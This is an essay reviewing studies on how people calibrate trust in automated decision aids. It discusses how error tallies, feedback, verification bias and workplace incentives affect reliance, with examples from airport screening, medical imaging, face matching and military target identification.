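In a second experiment, 49 new participants used an aid whose accuracy rose from 70% to 100% by the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. This time, trust rose until the fourth block and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that people should start using an aid only once it is reasonably reliable, and suggest about 70% as a guide.

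That advice is sensible, but the contrast between the two improving aids is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The researchers recruited the second group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two aids. In the first block, the second group also trusted its 70% aid less than the first group had trusted its 50% aid, so the first group's trust had more room to fall.

Participants did not rely fully on the aid even as their trust in it rose. In the second experiment, they scored between 80% and 85% throughout, although following the aid in the last three blocks would have given them 100%.

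In an account published by Dalhousie University, the researchers suggest that the lack of performance feedback in the first experiment contributed to the decline in trust. Participants who learned early on that the aid was poor may have stopped checking it and so missed its improvement. Without feedback, those who kept checking had only weak evidence of improvement, mainly a rise in how often the aid agreed with them. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone will agree with a 50%-accurate aid on half the images and with a perfect aid on 70% of them.

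A running error tally would have given participants better information, but slowly. The table lists the total it would have shown at the end of each block.

| Block | Improving aid | Its running total | Worsening aid | Its running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
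| 6 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

After 300 trials, each aid has made 75 errors, although one is now perfect and the other is no more accurate than chance. A count of the last 50 trials would show no errors for the first and 25 for the second.

### Adding feedback after each trial

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) did not find the same fall in trust in a similar experiment, also without feedback, reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. They analysed data from 80 online participants, half with an improving aid and half with a worsening one. This time, participants answered before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change their answers, so the researchers could measure how often they switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

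Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. Switching tended to rise with the improving aid and fall with the worsening one, by two or three percentage points per block. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Participants seem to have adjusted their reliance a little as the aid changed, but not their trust ratings.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) then added feedback. They randomly assigned 80 online participants to an aid that improved from 50% to 100% or one that declined from 100% to 50%, over six blocks of 50 trials. After every trial, participants learned the right answer and whether their own had been correct. They rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials.

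Trust stayed flat in both groups, as did self-confidence, although the researchers had expected trust to follow the aid's accuracy. Participants who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had become the less accurate of the two. The statistical test for this difference seems to treat each person's blocks as independent observations, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

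The results suggest that trial-by-trial feedback is not enough to make trust follow a changing aid. They are weaker evidence for Holland and Neyedli's conclusion that feedback stabilised trust, which they based on the fall in trust in both of the original groups. This experiment had no group without feedback, and trust was also flat in the 2024 experiment, where nobody received feedback. The results provide little evidence about tallies, because participants had to keep count themselves.

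Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, which the researchers take as a sign of complacency, especially among those who started with the reliable aid. But this would happen even if reliance never changed. If someone who is right 70% of the time switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, their final accuracy will be halfway between their own and the aid's, which is 60% with the 50% aid and 85% with the perfect one. To show complacency, the researchers would have needed to measure how often participants followed advice that contradicted their own judgement.

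### Feedback on the aid or on the operator

Showing operators the aid's results instead of their own might help them notice sooner that the aid has changed. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, compared the two kinds of feedback in a target-identification task. Ten participants received feedback on the automation's performance and another ten on their own. Both groups worked through four scenarios in which the automation's reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time.

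Participants who saw the automation's performance adjusted their estimates of its reliability sooner after it changed, especially when the change was large and lasted longer. Their trust ratings and their own performance were no different. With ten people in each group, though, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a useful effect on trust or performance.

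Small or brief changes are hard for anyone to detect. If an aid's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, an observer who knows that these are the only two possible accuracies needs roughly ten results to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the drop. If it drops only to 80%, the observer needs nearly 70. Real operators don't know the possible accuracies in advance, and *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that people's observations of such changes depart from what the probabilities predict.

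Another possibility is to warn operators when their trust is inappropriate, without giving them figures. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants managing uncrewed vehicles were told, whenever their trust didn't suit the situation, to take their time and check the display carefully. This instruction, which included no information about how good the aid had become, did not improve their use of the automation.

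### Separate tallies for clear and foggy images

An average can mislead even when neither the aid nor the operator has changed. In this invented example, both judge 200 images, 50 of which are foggy.

| | Right on 150 clear images | Right on 50 foggy images | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 144 | 30 | 174 |
| Operator | 120 | 38 | 158 |
| Aid on clear, operator on foggy | 144 | 38 | 182 |

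In total, the aid gets 16 more images right than the operator. But an operator who can choose image by image would do better to use the aid only on clear images, which gives eight more correct answers than using the aid on every image.

The total would also mislead an operator who moved somewhere foggier. At these rates, the aid and the operator are equally accurate when half the images are foggy. If 70% are foggy, the aid will be right on about 71% of images and the operator on 77%. A recent-trial window would eventually show the aid's decline, but would make it look as though the aid had deteriorated. Separate tallies would show that its accuracy on each kind of image had not changed, and that more of the images were now the kind it handled badly.

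The tally must still score both parties on every image, including those where the operator ignored the aid. If the operator has divided the work in the best way, a tally that counts only the images each party decided will show the aid right on 96% and the operator on 76%. An operator who responds by giving the aid the foggy images too will drop from 182 correct answers to 174.

The operator's lead of eight on foggy images is suggestive but rests on only 50 trials. If the two were equally good in fog, the operator would still lead by at least that much by chance about one time in 20. A few broad categories are therefore better than many narrow ones, because each contains more trials, and they are also easier to apply. Strickland and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2019) as finding that how well people worked with an AI depended on how simple its failure conditions were and how consistently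 it failed under them.

Operators also need their own score for each category, because they should not always overrule the aid on the images where it is weakest. If this operator were right on only 25 of the 50 foggy images, they should use the aid there as well, even though it is much less accurate in fog.

Information about only the aid can encourage people to overrule it too often. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which an aid reported its confidence in each piece of advice. Participants relied on it less when its confidence was low. They rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice, with no net benefit.

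### Separate counts of misses and false alarms

An aid can also change the kind of error it makes without changing how many it makes. Suppose a software update makes a detector less likely to report a soldier. The table shows its errors before and after the update on 200 images, half of which contain a soldier.

| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss is five times as serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
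| Detector before the update | 4 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Detector after the update | 16 | 4 | 20 | 84 |
| Operator | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 |

The total stays at 20 errors, so neither a running total nor a recent-trial window would reveal the change, even though the operator should stop relying on the detector after the update. Separate counts of misses and false alarms would show why, and would let operators weigh the two kinds of error to suit their situation. After the update, the detector is the better choice only if a miss is less than about 2.7 times as serious as a false alarm.

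The counts should also come with the number of images of each kind, such as "16 misses in 100 images with a soldier". If only 10 of the next 200 images contain a soldier and the error rates stay the same, the updated detector should make about 1.6 misses and 7.6 false alarms, and the operator one miss and 38 false alarms. If a miss still counts as much as five false alarms, the weighted total is about 16 for the detector and 43 for the operator, so the operator should use the detector after all.

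Operators may not draw these conclusions on their own. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who learned the false-alarm rate of a target-recognition aid trusted it more than people who did not. But they trusted an aid with a high false-alarm rate as much as one with a low rate. This may have been reasonable, because the two aids were equally reliable overall and which one is better depends on how serious each type of error is.

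## Giving operators error tallies at work

Experimenters know which photographs contain a soldier because they chose the photographs. They also record each student's answer before showing the detector's, and they give both the same photographs to judge. An employer who wants to show staff an error tally has to arrange all of this during real work, where the operator and the aid are needed because the right answer isn't already known.

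### A first verdict on the same cases

If operators answer only after seeing the aid's answer, their score partly reflects the aid's accuracy. For example, if they switch to the aid's answer in half of their disagreements, the tally will show only half of the aid's real advantage over operators working alone.

Recording a first verdict takes time, and *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that many airports give security officers 15 seconds to judge each X-ray image. To save time, an employer could hold back the aid's verdict on only a random one case in ten, then show it after the operator has answered but before anyone acts on the answer. The choice should be random because operators who pick the cases may pick the ones they feel sure about.

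Dividing cases between operators and an aid can also make it unfair to compare their error tallies. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* describes expert operators and algorithms searching sonar images for mines, with the images divided between them using a map of seafloor difficulty. As with the clear and foggy images, a fair tally would have to score both on the same cases. Running the algorithm on the operators' images takes little effort, but operators would also have to judge a sample of the algorithm's images.

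### Cases that nobody checks

Employers often learn the right answer only for cases that looked suspicious. A hospital takes a biopsy when a scan shows a possible tumour, and airport staff open a bag when they suspect a weapon. Error rates calculated from such cases can be badly wrong, a problem known as verification bias.

In an invented example, 100 scans each contain a tumour. The operator and the aid both flag 60, the operator alone flags 10, the aid alone flags 15, and neither flags the other 15.

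| Scans the hospital checks | Tumours it confirms | Operator's recorded misses | Aid's recorded misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Those that either flags | 85 | 15 | 10 |
| Those the operator flags | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Those the aid flags | 75 | 15 | 0 |

If the hospital checks only the scans that the operator or the aid flags, the tally leaves out the 15 tumours that both missed. The operator then seems to find 82% of tumours instead of 70%, and the aid 88% instead of 75%. These figures would mislead anyone who wants to know how many patients go home with an undetected tumour.

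It doesn't affect the comparison, however. The aid still has five fewer errors than the operator, because cases on which they agree don't change the difference. An employer who only wants to know which makes fewer errors can therefore check just the disagreements.

The comparison fails when only the operator's flags, or only the aid's, lead to a check. If the hospital takes biopsies only when the operator is suspicious, the operator appears never to miss a tumour. The 15 tumours that only the aid found may even be recorded as its false alarms. An operator who had been relying on the aid might stop after seeing this tally, and bad record-keeping would then have caused entrenched disuse.

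Some airports work much like this. Their explosives detectors mark a suspicious area on the X-ray image, and the officer decides whether the alarm is genuine before anyone opens the bag. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm for a further search, because officers can miss other weapons while dealing with a false alarm. The change would also show whether the alarms that officers now dismiss are genuine.

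To estimate how many targets the operator and the aid both miss, someone has to recheck cases that both cleared. A random sample works poorly for this when targets are rare. If 10,000 cleared scans include 15 tumours, a random sample of 500 has a 46% chance of containing none of them.

### Exercises with known targets

The military can avoid this problem by planting the targets. The organisers of a combat exercise know where they put each vehicle and which side it belongs to. *Underwater threat recognition* (2019) used sonar images from real mine countermeasures exercises off the Belgian coast, over a test area that contained several planted targets. The right answers are less certain for everything else on the seabed, since an object that nobody planted could still be a mine.

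A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which professionals saw an error tally for combat identification or mine detection. The nearest recent evidence on how military professionals rely on automation is *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Seventeen Army aviators each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, in which they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance fell below a threshold. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

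The aviators did not use the more reliable automation significantly more. Their trust ratings, whether given before the trials or after each one, didn't predict how long they left the automation on. The task mattered much more. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials, but system monitoring in only 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

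The report describes no error tally, so its results do not show that professionals ignore one. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both levels of reliability good enough. The aviators may instead not have noticed the difference, which would be understandable after five minutes of doing four tasks at once. Showing them a tally would help to separate these explanations, because aviators who hadn't noticed the difference should start to use the 90% automation more.

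The aviators' equal use of the automation may not have been a mistake either, because someone with three other tasks may well perform the fourth worse than automation that is 70% reliable. With only 17 people, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

### Biopsies and follow-up scans

In medical imaging, a biopsy can confirm whether a suspicious scan shows cancer. A scan that looks clear is harder to check, because a missed tumour may go unnoticed for months, until the patient develops symptoms or returns for another scan.

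By then the hospital may have updated its software, and the tally would describe a version no longer in use. The hospital could run the new version on stored scans whose outcomes it now knows, as long as the developers didn't train it on those scans. It can't update the radiologists' side of the tally this way. Their old verdicts show how well they read scans at the time, and rereading the scans would take them many hours.

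A search found no 2025 or 2026 study in which radiologists saw an error tally, so its effect on them is unknown. Huegli and colleagues cite work by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) on radiologists who used a computer aid to look for breast cancer. The computer's marks helped them more when they were in the right place than when they were elsewhere on the image. A useful tally would therefore have to score where the aid pointed as well as whether it flagged the scan.

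### Planted weapons in X-ray images

Airports have the most developed system for producing test cases with known answers. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener (the officer inspecting the image) reports a suspicious object, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. It also records every planted item that the screener misses.

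In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 professional screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who detected more of the planted images also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that scores on the planted images reflect real skill. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images, so the scores probably overstate how well they detect real items.

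Part of the reason may be that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on such images. In almost one image in six, the planted item lined up poorly with the other objects, which made it easier to spot. The effect on the overall score was small, as the researchers estimate that without these flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%.

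These scores cover only the screeners, and a tally also needs the aid's errors. The X-ray machines in the study by Buser and colleagues had no automatic explosives detection, so there was no aid to compare with the screeners. An airport that has an aid could run it on the same planted images, but a bomb that looks artificial may not be equally easy for software and people to detect.

The scores also leave out false alarms, so a screener or an aid that flagged every bag would get a perfect score. The system counted the bags that screeners rejected when it had planted nothing, but many of these bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Some systems avoid this problem by inserting complete images of bags, including harmless ones, so that an alarm on one of the harmless images is clearly an error.

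An airport would also have to wait before the tallies reliably showed that an aid was slightly better than a screener. Suppose a screener finds 88% of planted items and an aid finds 92%, with independent errors. After 100 planted items, there is about a 20% chance that the aid's tally is no better than the screener's. After 345, the average number of planted images that screeners in the study saw every six months, the chance is about 5%.

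### Professionals with an explosives detector

The experiment by Huegli and colleagues shows how professionals use an aid when they know roughly how good it is. They analysed the results of 99 airport screeners, who looked for bombs, guns and knives with a simulated explosives detector. It marked 75% of the bombs and raised a false alarm on 7% of the other images. The researchers told the screeners these rates and gave them feedback after each of 66 practice images. They gave no feedback during the 534 test images and never showed the screeners an error tally.

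The screeners followed correct alarms much more often than false ones. With the detector's help, they found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, depending on the group, so they must have found many that it missed. They rated their trust in the detector at only about 3 out of 7, but evidently still made good use of its alarms. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how much the detector helped them.

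The detector's marks were on the image from the start, so the screeners' results don't show how many errors they would make unaided and can't be used for their side of a tally. The detector's side is also difficult to count because it was built to find only bombs. Judged on bombs alone, it made 48 errors in 534 images, an accuracy of 91%. In one group, it raised no alarm on any of the 64 images with a gun or knife. If the tally counted those as misses, the detector would have 112 errors and an accuracy of 79%, and screeners might distrust its bomb alarms for no good reason.

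In another group, the detector raised false explosives alarms on half of the images with a gun or knife, marking the wrong part of the bag. A tally that recorded only whether the bag needed a search would count these alarms as successes. Yet screeners in that group missed more knives than screeners whose detector raised false alarms only on harmless bags.

Newer software highlights guns and knives too. *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), from the aviation security research centre CASRA, describes an eye-tracking study of how this software changes screeners' searches. The findings are to follow.

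### Matching faces with a recognition system

Identity checks can also use planted test items, such as pairs of photographs that the employer knows show two different people. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested this kind of task on 160 novices recruited online. Participants first judged 40 pairs of faces alone, then judged 40 equally difficult pairs while seeing a simulated facial recognition system's answers. The researchers told them that the system was right 95% of the time, but gave them feedback on only three example pairs.

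Participants judged 82.2% of pairs correctly on their own and 91.3% with the system. They would have reached 95% by accepting all its answers. Only 37 of the 160 did better than that, including 15 who made no errors.

Overconfidence doesn't explain this very well. After the first 40 pairs, participants guessed on average that they were 64% accurate alone, far below the true figure, and that the system was 88% accurate. An accurate tally would have raised both estimates and cut the system's apparent lead from 24 percentage points to 13. Participants who thought the system had a larger lead tended to gain more from it, so a tally might have made some of them rely on it less, even though it would still have shown the system well ahead. This is conjecture, since no participant saw a tally.

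Participants also predicted that they would be right on only 81.5% of pairs with the system's help, and 79% of them expected to score below 95%. They may have planned to overrule the system even though they knew this would lower their accuracy, which would be an intent error. They may also not have realised that they could score 95% by always agreeing with it.

Trust in the system also had a drawback. The system was wrong on two pairs in the second set, and participants who said they trusted it judged an average of 1.06 of these correctly, compared with 1.55 of two similar pairs that they had judged alone. A tally that led staff to accept every answer would raise the average participant's accuracy, but it would also remove the reason for having a person there. Carragher and colleagues note that professionals who use such systems regularly may trust them more than novices do, so border officers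 could respond differently.

### When the employer sees the numbers

A low score may have more serious consequences for an airport screener than for the students, who lost some cafeteria coupons if they did worse than the contrast detector. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold on planted images, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

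Scores with such consequences need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images it takes to tell screeners apart reliably. They measured reliability on a scale from 0, where the differences between scores are pure chance, to 1, where they are entirely real. Testing experts recommend at least 0.8 when a result affects an individual. In the last six months of the study, reaching 0.8 took 324 images per screener, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that, so many scores were too imprecise for decisions about individuals.

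For example, a screener who finds 88% of planted items in the long run has about a one in seven chance of scoring below 85% over 100 images. If the airport sets its threshold at 85%, this screener could end up in extra training through bad luck.

None of these studies scored staff against a machine and showed the result to their employer, so the effects of doing this are conjecture. One danger is that staff would agree with the aid to protect themselves. If an officer wrongly overrules the aid, a manager can easily blame them, but an officer who wrongly follows it can point to its better record. Reliance would then rise, including in some cases where the officer's own judgement was better.

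Staff could also react in the opposite way, because the desire to compete with a machine may be much stronger when the machine threatens their jobs. An operator who thinks a good score for the aid will lead to redundancies has a reason to refuse the aid or dispute the tally, even if they privately accept the figures. Scenario training of the kind that reduced disuse among students would do little to ease that fear.

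Rewards for high scores could also distort screeners' work. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners who look for signs of an artificial image might miss real threats. A bonus for finding planted items would give them more reason to look for those signs. If false alarms don't lower the scores, a bonus would encourage screeners to reject too many bags.

An employer could reduce these pressures by showing each operator their own tally in private and giving managers only team totals. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some teams to private tallies and others to tallies that managers can see. They would need to measure reliance separately for the kinds of case that the aid handles better than operators do and the kinds it handles worse. Reliance should rise in both if managers' access makes operators copy the aid to protect themselves, and fall in both if it makes them compete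 with the aid.
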